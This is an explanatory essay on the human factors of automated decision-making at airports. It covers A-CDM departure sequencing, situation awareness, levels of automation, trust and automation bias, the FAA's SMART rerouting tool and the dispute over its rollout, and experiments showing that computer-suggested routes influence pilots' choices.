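# Human factors of automated decision-making in airports and other shared, time-critical operations

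## How an airport's decisions are shared, and what the main terms mean

Human factors is the study of what people notice, how they decide and where they go wrong when they work with technical systems, and of how designers can fit machines and procedures to them. Automation has been one of its main subjects since engineers began giving autopilots and control-room computers work that people used to do. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human once carried out.

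Decisions at an airport are difficult to automate because controllers, pilots, airlines, ground handlers and airport staff depend on one another minute by minute but answer to different organisations, and no single person sees or commands the whole operation. AI systems already predict when an aircraft will be ready to leave its stand, and software already proposes the order in which aircraft depart. Both could take over more of the decisions. We need to understand how people currently divide the work before we can ask what they should do if that happens.

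### Who decides, and how fast

The tower controller, who separates aircraft on and near the runway and issues their clearances, has the least time to make decisions. A jet approaching at 140 knots (about 72 metres a second) is some fifty seconds from the runway when it is two nautical miles out. In that time the controller has to notice that a truck or another aircraft is in the way, tell the crew to break off the landing and hear them confirm. Pilots have similarly little time. A captain can abandon a take-off, or decline a clearance that looks unsafe, without asking anyone. Airliners also carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which can issue a resolution advisory (an instruction to climb or descend). The crew then has about five seconds to begin the manoeuvre.

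The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, says an airport's rescue and firefighting service should aim to reach any point of an operational runway within three minutes in good conditions. The officer in charge decides what to send, but the vehicles can safely cross a runway only once the controller has stopped the traffic.

Ground handlers are the companies that unload and load an aircraft's passengers, baggage and cargo. They plan over tens of minutes, moving crews and equipment between stands. The airport operator assigns stands and gates and keeps the pavement usable, making decisions over minutes to hours. The airline's operations centre plans further ahead in the day, working out where each aircraft, crew and connecting passenger has to be next. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers*, by Akhtar, a flight operations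 supervisor in Doha, describes dispatchers who each follow ten to twenty flights at once. Under American-style rules, a dispatcher shares responsibility for each flight's safety with its captain.

The traffic manager balances demand against capacity over minutes to hours and does not separate individual aircraft. In Europe, the intergovernmental organisation EUROCONTROL does much of this work at its Network Manager Operations Centre in Brussels. When planned flights exceed the capacity of an airport or a piece of airspace, the centre gives each affected flight a calculated take-off time. According to Schiphol's *A-CDM Manual* (2024), the centre issues that time two hours before the flight is expected to leave its stand.

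### One departure through A-CDM

Airport collaborative decision-making (A-CDM) is a procedure for sharing target times for each flight among the airport, airlines, handlers and air traffic control. Without A-CDM, according to Cappellazzo's EUROCONTROL presentation *What is A-CDM*, planners work from schedules that airlines drew up months earlier, or from flight plans that arrive about three hours before departure and often become outdated, and controllers serve whichever aircraft first reports ready. A-CDM replaces "first come, first served" with "best planned, best served". According to Munich Airport's *A-CDM Connectivity Status* (2021), 31 European airports had adopted it by May 2021, and they accounted for 36% of the network's departures.

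The procedure depends on three target times. EUROCONTROL's *Airport CDM Implementation* (2012), the reference manual, defines the target off-block time as the airline's or handler's estimate of when the aircraft will be ready to move as soon as the tower agrees, with its doors closed, the boarding bridge removed and the pushback vehicle in place. The target take-off time reserves a place on the runway. The target start-up approval time is when the crew can expect permission to start engines and push back. Local definitions differ; Schiphol's off-block time does not require the pushback vehicle to be in place, so a flight there can meet its target and still be waiting for the vehicle.

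Take a flight with a target off-block time of 10:00 (all the times in this example are illustrative). Taxiing takes 12 minutes, so the aircraft could take off at 10:12. Earlier departures fill the runway, though, and the first free place is at 10:20. The departure manager, which is the software that builds the sequence, works backwards from there:

target start-up time = target take-off time − taxi time = 10:20 − 12 minutes = 10:08

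The aircraft waits eight minutes at the stand with its engines off instead of queueing at the runway with them running. Waits of that length are ordinary. *A-CDM OPS Manual ARN* (Hansson, 2019), the manual for Stockholm Arlanda, gives a standard rate of 35 departures an hour when one runway handles all of them, and a peak-hour gap of up to ten minutes between readiness and start-up. The crew can ask for start-up within five minutes either side of the target, here from 10:03 to 10:13. The 12-minute taxi time is also an estimate. Schiphol assumes 14 minutes until the flight has a runway, then uses a figure based on past traffic between that stand and that runway.

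Suppose the turnaround now slips by 15 minutes. At 9:40, cameras at the stand show baggage loading falling behind, and an AI model predicts that the aircraft will be ready at 10:15. The earliest possible take-off is now 10:27, so the flight cannot use its 10:20 place. The same AI system re-sequences the departures and gives that place to an aircraft that held 10:24. This second aircraft has a ten-minute taxi, so its start-up moves from 10:14 to 10:10. The late flight gets a place at 10:31, with start-up at 10:19.

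Many people need to know about this change. The handler needs the tug eleven minutes later than planned at one stand and four minutes earlier at another. The airline's operations centre has to consider connecting passengers and the crew's hours. The airport operator has a stand that stays occupied until 10:19 and may have an arrival due on it. The traffic managers in Brussels need the new take-off time, and at Arlanda, as Hansson explains, any change of more than five minutes triggers a message to them. Arlanda also checks the target off-block time against the flight plan and allows it to be at most 15 minutes late. This flight is at that limit, so if it were delayed by another minute, someone would have to amend the flight plan.

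Both crews also need their new start-up times, which can reach them by more than one route. Dublin Airport's *A Ground Handlers Guide to A-CDM EIDW* says the airline or handler is responsible for giving the pilot the start-up time, but the controller passes on any change after the clearance by voice. Dublin Airport's *A Pilots Guide to ACDM EIDW* says that if a delay at that stage is longer than five minutes, the pilot should inform the controller while the airline or handler sends in a new off-block time. The delay is then reported through two organisations, whose information may differ for a minute or two.

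Some of those involved have more power to object than others. The handler can contest the prediction. Arlanda's platform already changes off-block times by itself when an inbound aircraft is late. In Hansson's example, an aircraft lands at 13:43 and needs 15 minutes to taxi and at least 25 minutes for its turnaround, so the platform replaces the planned off-block time of 14:15 with 14:23. A handler who is sure of a faster turnaround can put 14:15 back. Controllers can always change the sequence. They can also change the order at the runway, because Frankfurt Airport's *Definitions* distinguishes the order in which aircraft leave their stands from the order in which controllers line them up for take-off. Either captain can decline to start. The airline whose flight the system moved forward has fewer options. The sequence should take its preferences into account, but on the day it can influence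 the sequence mainly through its own off-block time, and it may be too late to object by the time its operations centre has telephoned the tower.

People sometimes have to resolve conflicts between automated systems. If a flight has a calculated take-off time from Brussels, that time normally takes priority over the local one. When the two are incompatible, each system's update can trigger another from the other system. Schiphol calls this a ping-pong effect, and the controller responsible for outbound planning ends it by putting the flight into the sequence by hand. People also take over when the central system fails. Departures then revert to first come, first served, and controllers guide every flight, which they can do only if they still know where everything is. An operator is "out of the loop" when they have lost track of a process that a machine has been running and are slow to take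 over.

### Situation awareness

Such an operator lacks situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in these three levels. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) treats her model as the accepted one in aviation.

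A runway conflict illustrates all three levels of awareness. The tower controller sees on the ground radar that a taxiing aircraft has passed its holding point and that an arrival is two miles out (perception). The controller then understands that the taxiing aircraft has entered the runway on which the arrival is cleared to land (comprehension), and works out that it will still be there in fifty seconds (projection). The order to break off the landing is a decision, which draws on awareness but is separate from it, so a controller may be fully aware and still choose badly.

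An experienced operator can perform satisfactorily with poor awareness, as Nguyen and colleagues note, and a novice can understand the situation well but still perform poorly. A smooth shift is therefore weak evidence that anyone was following events. Operators also tend not to notice when they lose awareness. In the review's account of pilots, a pilot's mental picture begins to differ from reality, and the pilot keeps fitting each new event into it until one does not fit.

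Critics have called the concept circular because an investigator who infers lost awareness from a wrong action cannot then use the lost awareness to explain that action. The objection is fair for much commentary on accidents, but it is weaker when researchers measure awareness separately, by questioning people during a task, and then test whether the answers predict performance.

At an airport, the harder problem is that several people need awareness at once. A-CDM manuals promise common situational awareness, but the platform mostly distributes information for the first level. For example, everyone can see that the off-block time is now 10:15, but the handler also knows that a broken loader caused the change and suspects that 10:15 is optimistic. The controller has only the time. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model by Shu and Furuta in which team members need sound beliefs about what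 the others know and intend, so that one person can catch another's error. They don't need identical pictures of the situation, which would be unrealistic and could all be wrong.

### Stages and levels of automation

The word "automated" can describe both a camera that counts suitcases and a program that moves aircraft. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes such cases by the stage of work being automated and the level of automation. The four stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action, and a designer can automate each to a different level. For acquisition, a low level might mean highlighting some items on a screen, and a higher one filtering out the rest. For analysis, the levels range from projecting a trend to combining many variables into one value.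 For decision and action, the paper uses a ten-level scale that goes back to earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. The right-hand column below applies this scale to the flight that lost its 10:20 place.

| Level | What the computer does | The late departure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The controller works out a new order alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every feasible order |
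| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three orders |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one order; the controller enters it or another |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The controller presses "accept" and the new times go out |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time for a veto | The times go out in 60 seconds unless the controller stops them |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs | The times go out and the controller gets a notice |
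| 8 | Acts, and informs only if asked | The controller learns of the change by looking it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs only if it decides to | A notice appears only for changes that the software ranks as important |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring people | The times go out and the software accepts no correction |

The degree of automation is how much of the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting the machine does in total. A decision aid is a system that stays at level 4 or below, where it ranks, recommends or warns while a person acts.

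Camera systems that watch the turnaround are highly automated in the first two stages and not at all in the last two. The Zurich firm Assaia has installed its system at about 1,500 gates, according to Travel Weekly's *How AI-driven platforms are helping airlines improve their airport turn times*, and reports in its own case study that the system cut Alaska Airlines' turnaround times at Seattle by 12%. Schiphol's *How Deep Turnaround Enhances A-CDM Efficiency* (2024) promotes a similar product that predicts off-block times, arguing that handling agents seldom have time to keep their estimates current. Both claims come from organizations that sell these systems. NASA reports a more modest gain from using machine-learning predictions to manage ground operations at two Dallas airports in 2022, which saved over 24,000 pounds of fuel, roughly what one single-aisle jet burns in four or five hours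 of flight.

Arlanda's automatic off-block update goes further. It gathers the landing estimate, does the calculation, chooses the new off-block time and enters it in the shared record, where the handler can see and reverse it. It works at level 7 for that small decision.

The departure manager is harder to place because its level depends on which action is being classified. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Synchronising departure management starts with pre-departure sequencing* names Amsterdam, Dublin and Copenhagen among the airports that have one. At Arlanda, controllers treat its output as a proposal, which suggests level 4, and no aircraft moves until a controller clears it. But the software continuously recalculates start-up times, and the platform passes them on without anyone approving each one. Handlers use those times to send tugs, and crews use them to plan. The departure manager is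 therefore a decision aid for moving aircraft, but it already works at level 7 when it publishes a time on which a dozen people then act.

The scale is also limited in an airport because it assumes one computer and one human. In the 10:20 case, the controller might be at level 5, pressing "accept", while the handler, the two crews and the second airline are at level 7 for the same change, because they are told about it only after it has been made.

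### Trust, and what people do with it

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will help them in an uncertain situation. It is an attitude, and people do not always act on it. A dispatcher may trust the fuel software and still check its figure, or may doubt the figure and use it anyway because the flight has to leave in four minutes.

Compliance is the behaviour of acting as an alarm or recommendation indicates. Reliance, in the narrow sense that research on alarms needs, is taking no action because the system has raised no alarm, though many writers use the word for any dependence on a machine. For example, Arlanda's platform raises an alert if boarding has not begun 15 minutes before the target off-block time. A coordinator who sees the alert and telephones the gate is complying, while one who leaves a flight alone because no alert has appeared is relying. False alarms give people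 grounds to stop complying, and alarms that fail to sound give them grounds to stop relying. The same distinction applies to the conflict alert, which warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come too close.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. Suppose predicted off-block times are badly wrong for one flight in twenty. A planner who handles forty departures in a shift should expect about two bad predictions, and is complacent if they go a week without checking any predictions against what is happening at the stands. If the error rate were one in a hundred thousand, a week without checks would be reasonable. Therefore, nobody can fairly call a planner complacent without knowing how often the system fails.

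Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, the handler's supervisor enters 10:15 because the screen predicts it, without radioing the ramp crew, who have already fixed the loader and would have said 10:05. Automation bias is a fault in making a particular decision, whereas complacency is a fault in monitoring over time, though a tired person can easily show both.

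Over-reliance is the general term for depending on a system more than its reliability warrants, whether by following its advice or by assuming that nothing is wrong when it gives no alert. To prevent this, most designers aim for calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. A supervisor with calibrated trust would accept the prediction for a routine short-haul turnaround, but would call the ramp staff to check on the first snowy morning of the year, when the model has data from few similar days.

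### What people should do once a machine can decide

The software in the 10:20 example can produce a new order almost at once. A person checking it has to call the ramp, look at the taxiways and consider the other airline, which might take three or four minutes of the available half hour. On the runway, the whole process has to fit into fifty seconds.

One view is that people should keep the final say, so the machine recommends an action and carries it out only if a human approves, as at level 5. Another is that approving recommendations demands too little of people to maintain their judgement. On this view, the machine should do much of the sensing and analysis but help people reason instead of recommending an action. Others would let the machine act alone where seconds count, at level 7 or above, and have people supervise the overall arrangement instead of each decision. Controllers may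 not want this. In one study that Akhtar reviews, they preferred to keep short-term tactical actions for themselves and were more willing to delegate long-term planning, which is nearly the opposite division of work.

In all three views, the machine can make the decision at least some of the time, but the views differ on what the people around it should do once it can.

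## The view that people should keep the final say

A model that recommends a route or a departure order works only from the data connected to it. In the late-departure example, the screen still showed 10:15 after the ramp crew had fixed the loader. A tower controller may know that the colleague at the next position is a trainee, or may have heard a pilot hesitate while reading back a clearance. If a person has to accept each recommendation before anyone acts on it, this kind of knowledge can still change the outcome without a new data feed.

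A person and a machine together should then make fewer mistakes than the machine alone, but only if the person does not refuse too much good advice. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a reviewer stops 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly refuses 2% of the good ones. Twenty bad recommendations get through and the reviewer throws away 19 good ones, which makes 39 mistakes instead of 50. A more suspicious reviewer who refuses 5% of the good ones makes about 67 mistakes, and the operation would have done better without any review. In general, review pays when

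catch rate × error rate × cost of a bad action > false refusal rate × (1 − error rate) × cost of a lost good action

Refusing a good recommendation and accepting a bad one rarely do equal harm. A traffic manager who refuses a good reroute leaves a flight on its original plan, which wastes some minutes and fuel. One who accepts a bad reroute might send a stream of aircraft into airspace where too few controllers are on duty. The difference matters more as software improves. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and both errors do equal harm, a reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong ones would have to refuse fewer than six in 10,000 good ones to do more good than harm. If accepting a bad recommendation does fifty times as much harm as refusing a good one, the reviewer can refuse about three in 100 good ones. Human approval therefore makes most sense where accepting a bad recommendation does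 much more harm than refusing a good one. The 60% catch rate is an assumption, and a later section covers how many errors people actually catch.

The other main argument for this view is that people can be held responsible for their decisions. US regulations make the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of the aircraft, and controllers answer for the clearances they issue. After an incident, investigators can ask these people for their reasons, and their employers can retrain them or take them off duty. A model can't be held accountable in this way, and its supplier is far removed from the decisions made during operations.

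Requiring human approval also lets an agency introduce a system gradually. The agency can start with one region or one kind of decision, record which recommendations people refuse and why, and extend the system once people rarely have good reason to refuse. If the software performs poorly, people go on working as before. The United States is now trying this arrangement on a national scale.

### SMART, from contract to national use

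The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, announced on 22 June 2026 in *MODERN SKIES* that it had chosen the company Air Space Intelligence to supply Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). The contract runs for 12 years and is worth $875 million, according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. It also pays for Flow Management Data and Services, which will become the technical backbone of the FAA's national Command Center. SMART is an enhancement within that system.

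The FAA's reason for buying SMART is that planners lack a common picture. Weather, airport capacity and other data sit in separate systems, and staff often combine them using numerous screens and spreadsheets. Airlines plan from different data. As a result, planners may not notice a conflict between flights until they are at the gate, taxiing or already in the air, according to the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*. SMART is meant to find these conflicts earlier. Air Space Intelligence's chief executive describes the technology as commercially proven, since major airlines already use it.

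On 16 June the FAA's senior certification adviser, Steve Fulton, described a "bounded introduction" of SMART that would cover only traffic at 24,000 feet and above, as Centre for Aviation's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) reported. The agency had not yet named a supplier and still had to define key functions. It awarded the contract on 22 June and began using SMART in the Washington area 91 days later, on 21 September. On 10 November it extended the system to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres, whose controllers handle aircraft between airports.

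Washington was a sensitive place to begin because an airliner and a military helicopter had collided near Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. SMART would not have been the tool to prevent that collision, because it manages traffic flow and does not keep aircraft a safe distance apart.

### How a recommendation reaches a controller

The FAA's SMART software draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing. It forecasts where aircraft will be and how many each part of the airspace can handle, and flags the places where weather or congestion will cause trouble. *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, explains that the FAA has usually closed off storms as large rectangular blocks. Real storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft can safely fly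 through. If a line of thunderstorms lay between Tampa and Dallas, the route of the FAA's best-known success with SMART, the software might propose a path through a gap that a rectangular block would have covered.

A team of specialists at a single site near Washington first examines the proposal along with the schedules and forecasts. They can drop it or send it to the Command Center, which relays it to the facilities along the route. Staff there decide whether to use it. If they do, a controller can clear the flight onto the new route, and the captain can still decline it. SMART makes the suggestion and people do everything after that, which puts it at level 4 on the ten-level scale for moving aircraft.

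*Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the software has no direct connection to the air traffic control system. Controllers still keep aircraft apart, whichever route the flights take, so a poor recommendation is unlikely to put two aircraft on a collision course unnoticed. It can still affect safety, because flow management is partly meant to keep controllers from having more aircraft than they can handle. If the forecast is wrong about a gap in a storm and twenty flights need new headings at once, the controller in that sector has to issue them all.

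SMART's timescale also makes it well suited to human approval. The FAA wants to use it to resolve problems before departure, in some cases days or weeks ahead. Even a specialist who doubts a proposal for the same afternoon has time to call someone, unlike a tower controller who has fifty seconds.

### What 180 reroutes can show

In a statement of 10 November that Ryan cites, the FAA credited SMART with helping to find new routes for 180 flights since September. On average, each flight was 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. One flight from Tampa to Dallas arrived 42 minutes sooner. Over 50 days, SMART helped reroute between three and four flights a day, saving about 30 hours of flying and 14,400 gallons of fuel in total.

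These savings are useful if they are real, but they have to be measured against what traffic managers would have done without SMART. Managers rerouted aircraft around storms long before it existed, and they might have found some of the same routes themselves. A shorter route for one flight can also delay others that needed the same airspace, and an average over the rerouted flights leaves those delays out.

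The figures are much weaker evidence about safety, even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a safety problem. If the chance of a problem on each reroute were *p*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)¹⁸⁰, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 1.7%. A perfect record would therefore be compatible with a problem on one reroute in sixty, whereas the industry counts its accidents per million flights.

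The average time saved per rerouted flight is almost no help in detecting over-reliance. Suppose that 196 of 200 recommendations would each save ten minutes and the other four would each add twenty. Specialists who stop all four bad ones would save an average of 10 minutes per rerouted flight, while specialists who approve everything without looking would save 9.4. A change in the weather could easily hide that difference. To tell the two groups apart, the FAA would need to count the recommendations that specialists and local staff refused, and find out afterwards how many of those they accepted were wrong. The acceptance rate alone would not be enough, because a high rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that no one is checking it.

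### The dispute over the rollout

Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said in April that "humans will separate airplanes" but that there had been no system for managing the national airspace before the day begins, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. The union objects to how the FAA went on to build such a system, not to the idea itself. It says the agency did not consult the union on design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026).

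House Democrats have made similar criticisms. On 13 October they asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. In the letter, quoted by ABC News, they wrote that front-line safety staff "apparently had little to no input" into its development and had received limited training. They also raised the possibility that the AI could invent safety-critical information or interfere with experienced controllers' decisions. The lawmakers were relying on what others had told them, but if the complaint about input is correct, it damages the FAA's own case. The argument for giving controllers the final say is that they know things the data do not contain, and designers can use that knowledge most easily before the system is running.

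More than two dozen lawmakers went further and asked the FAA to pause its use of a new AI tool (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). Don Beyer, whose Virginia district is close to Reagan National, helped lead the request. Only days earlier, he had said that a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

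Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published the 9 October letter asking for the pause. The signatories say that some safety workers had a few days' notice of the launch and others had none. They ask who approved SMART for operational use, whether the FAA completed its usual safety risk assessment, and whether anyone shortened or waived a review to meet the September date. They also ask how much weight staff should give a recommendation, whether staff can override one after their facility's leadership has accepted it, and where the FAA records such overrides. The signatories understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment, but SMART was deployed nationally on day 50.

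Airlines have publicly supported SMART. When the FAA announced the contract, Chris Sununu, head of the trade association Airlines for America, called the programme "an encouraging step forward" and expected more efficient routes and more predictable capacity. BigGo Finance also reports support from the chief executives of Delta and American. Airlines were less comfortable with the pace of the change. The October letter cites a Politico report, published three days before the launch, in which industry officials said the new tools were not ready to transform flight operations immediately.

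On 13 November, three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Officials blamed a telecommunications failure, and both the FAA and Air Space Intelligence said SMART had played no part. This is plausible because the software does not feed into the control system, and the critics have produced no evidence against it. But the failure made one of their questions more pressing, which was how traffic would be managed if SMART were unavailable. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats asked the FAA about its backup arrangements and for the data it had used to validate the system, with answers due by 30 November. They wrote that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" showing proper validation, and they cited reports that the agency might have retaliated against employees who questioned the speed of the rollout.

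The FAA declined to comment on that letter and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly. Bedford told Reuters that the agency will "make much better decisions if we have better decision-making tools", as The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool* reports. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, has called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge. His statement answers the fear that software is directing aircraft, but not the lawmakers' other concern that tired and overworked people may accept whatever the software recommends.

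### When the person in charge mainly carries the blame

The main objection to this view is that human operators can be blamed for failures over which they had only limited control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technical system and its makers.

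One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the command to close it. Operators thought the valve was closed and made the loss of coolant worse. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft they suddenly had to fly by hand. The people at the controls made serious errors in both cases, but Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those errors and paid less attention to the designers and managers who had shaped what the operators could see and do.

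The same could happen with a SMART reroute. Suppose a local traffic manager accepts a route through a storm gap, the gap closes, and turbulence injures passengers. The record shows who accepted the recommendation, but it may not show that the manager had ninety seconds to review it or that the specialists near Washington had already approved it. If the manager instead rejects the route and the gap stays open, a supervisor can read the software's estimate of the minutes lost. Managers therefore have an incentive to accept routes they doubt, because they have to explain a visible delay if they refuse but usually have nothing to explain if they accept.

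Elish's cases show that blame can be misplaced, but they are too few to show how often this happens, and they don't show that operators are never at fault. A controller who had ten minutes, good information and a clear reason to refuse would bear much of the responsibility for accepting.

Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's output, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". All three assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviews research suggesting that people generally cannot do this reliably, and that they often override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse.

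Green also argues that oversight policies do harm when they fail, because they make a doubtful system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the employee who approves the output, which shifts responsibility from the officials who bought the system to the staff who use it. Duffy's reply that controllers remain in charge is open to this objection, and would be stronger if the FAA published evidence that its specialists stop bad recommendations.

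But many of Green's examples come from settings such as criminal courts, where a judge may wait months to learn whether a prediction was right and never learns what would have happened after the opposite decision. Traffic managers find out within hours whether a storm gap stayed open, so they have a better chance to learn when the software fails, if someone shows them the results.

### Making refusal possible in practice

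Defenders of human authority can accept much of this and still blame how organisations arrange the work. A person with enough time, the right information and real authority to say no is in a different position from one who can only press "accept".

If a proper check takes four minutes, one specialist can make fifteen in an hour. If twenty recommendations arrive in that hour, even a conscientious specialist will have to pass some of them unchecked. To avoid this, the organisation can add staff, raise the threshold at which the software makes a recommendation, or let recommendations lapse when nobody has reviewed them. The last option depends on what the software does when nobody responds. At level 5 of the scale, it acts only if a person approves, so a busy specialist does no harm by falling behind. At level 6, it acts unless someone vetoes the action in time, so people have the least control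 in the busiest hours.

A reviewer often needs specific information. For a route through a storm gap, this includes the age of the radar picture, the forecast for when the aircraft will arrive, and the number of controllers working the sector beyond. It should also include what the previous reviewer checked. Otherwise the local manager either repeats the work or assumes someone else has done it.

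Authority is harder to design, but aviation has a good model. When a captain answers a clearance with "unable", the controller has to find another solution, and the captain does not have to win an argument first. Many airlines have tried to protect another kind of refusal by promising not to punish crews who abandon a landing. Yet Blajev and Curtis, in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), reported that crews abandon only about 3% of the approaches that fail their airline's own criteria for a stable approach. These pilots have legal authority, training and usually a written promise of protection, so the pressure to complete the plan is strong even without a machine recommending it.

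For SMART, a rule that local staff may refuse is not enough. Supervisors would also have to treat refusals as ordinary, and managers could not judge staff by their acceptance rates. If the reports of retaliation are true, that retaliation would undermine these measures, because an employee who saw colleagues punished for doubting the rollout would have good reason to keep quiet about a doubtful reroute.

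Green also leaves room for human involvement, but proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the system. The remaining disagreement is about who must prove what, and when. A supporter of gradual deployment would let the FAA gather its evidence while SMART is in use, since people can refuse its advice in the meantime. Green would want the evidence first, because people's ability to refuse the advice is what is in doubt.

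As a middle course for a planning tool like SMART, the FAA could run it alongside existing practice, have specialists record their preferred route before they see the software's, and compare the two. This would measure the software against human judgement and keep specialists in the habit of forming their own. Specialists who see the software's route first have the narrower task of finding faults in it.

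## The view that AI should support people's judgement instead of recommending an answer

Supporters of a second view would design the whole system so that people form their own plan first. The machine would gather evidence, watch for trouble and criticise that plan, but would not make one itself.

In the late-departure example, a recommending system shows the handler a time of 10:15 and a button to accept it. A supporting system might instead show that loading is six minutes behind, that the loader stopped at 9:31 and that the stand's tug is busy until 10:09. The handler knows that the crew has fixed the loader, which the software has no record of, and enters 10:05. The software then flags the clash with the tug, and the handler can find another tug or settle for 10:09.

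*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) uses the term backward reasoning for starting from a finished answer and looking for a reason to reject it. Forward reasoning starts from the situation and works towards a choice. Supporters expect forward reasoning to catch more errors, partly because people who build a plan have to look at things that a checker can skip. Two opinions are also more useful if neither has shaped the other. A pilot in the study compared this to good practice in the cockpit, where the captain asks for the first officer's opinion before naming a preferred airport, because a first officer who hears the captain's choice first will probably just agree.

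### How a poor route attracted pilots

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested what happens when a computer's plan appears first. They gave 30 airline pilots four flights whose planned routes had run into bad weather. All the pilots could consult the same maps, winds and forecasts, but each of three groups of ten had a different amount of help:

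- The first group sketched routes point by point, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- The second could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- The third had all these tools, but the computer displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, faced scattered thunderstorms, some rising 10,000 feet above the aircraft's maximum altitude. The computer treated the forecast as certain, so it first suggested an eastern route between two severe storm cells that could grow and merge. The researchers judged a western route clearly better. One of the ten sketchers chose the eastern route, as did three pilots in the second group and four in the third.

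One against four is a small difference in groups of ten. If the display had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 15% of the time. The first flight gives firmer evidence that the computer's route attracted people. All 30 pilots went north around a storm, but 18 of the 20 who could get a route from the computer took exactly the one it offered. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed farther from the storm. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.004), although both routes were reasonable and nobody in this case was drawn into danger.

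The sketchers seem to have been more cautious because they had to draw the route themselves. To draw the next leg, they zoomed in on the point where the route could turn south past the storm, and saw how close the route would come to it. Some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther than forecast. Most pilots given a finished route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

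The pilots who chose the poor eastern route had considered alternatives. Nine of the ten in the automatic group explored more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five sketchers and three in the second group. Several worked out the western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast near the end. They went back to the route already on the screen without asking whether it had a worse problem. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Telling these pilots to consider alternatives would therefore not have been enough.

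In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) combined results from the 30 pilots and from 27 airline dispatchers who did the same exercise. Brittleness here means that software fails in situations its designers did not foresee. The researchers concluded that an early suggestion can affect both how people assess a situation and how they compare their options. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder report in *Weasel* that the effect appeared weaker when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's solution. The 1997 paper also proposed that the computer could criticise a person's plan or show several plans at once, but did not test either idea.

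Leaving people to plan for themselves had drawbacks too. On the second flight, four of the ten sketchers went south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer than going north. Three sketchers had never opened the wind map. In the other two groups, 19 of 20 pilots went north. On the San Antonio flight, one sketcher went all the way around the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

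The trade-off can be roughly estimated from these results. Suppose that one flight in 100 meets weather the software misjudges as badly as it did on the San Antonio flight, and that the other 99 resemble the second flight. Showing a route automatically would save 40% of pilots eight minutes on those 99 flights, an average of 3.2 minutes per flight and about 317 minutes in all. It would also add 0.3 poor choices, so the airline would save about 1,050 minutes for every extra aircraft sent between the storm cells. That might be acceptable if the result were a rough ride, but not if it were likely to be a crash. The samples are too small for this to be more than an illustration, and the researchers designed both cases to be difficult.

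Layton and colleagues suggested that computers should still generate routes, but show the best one on each side of a storm so that pilots would have to compare them. They also suggested a warning when a route passed too close to a developing problem. They recognised that pilots might still fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one.

### Four ways to help a pilot choose an airport

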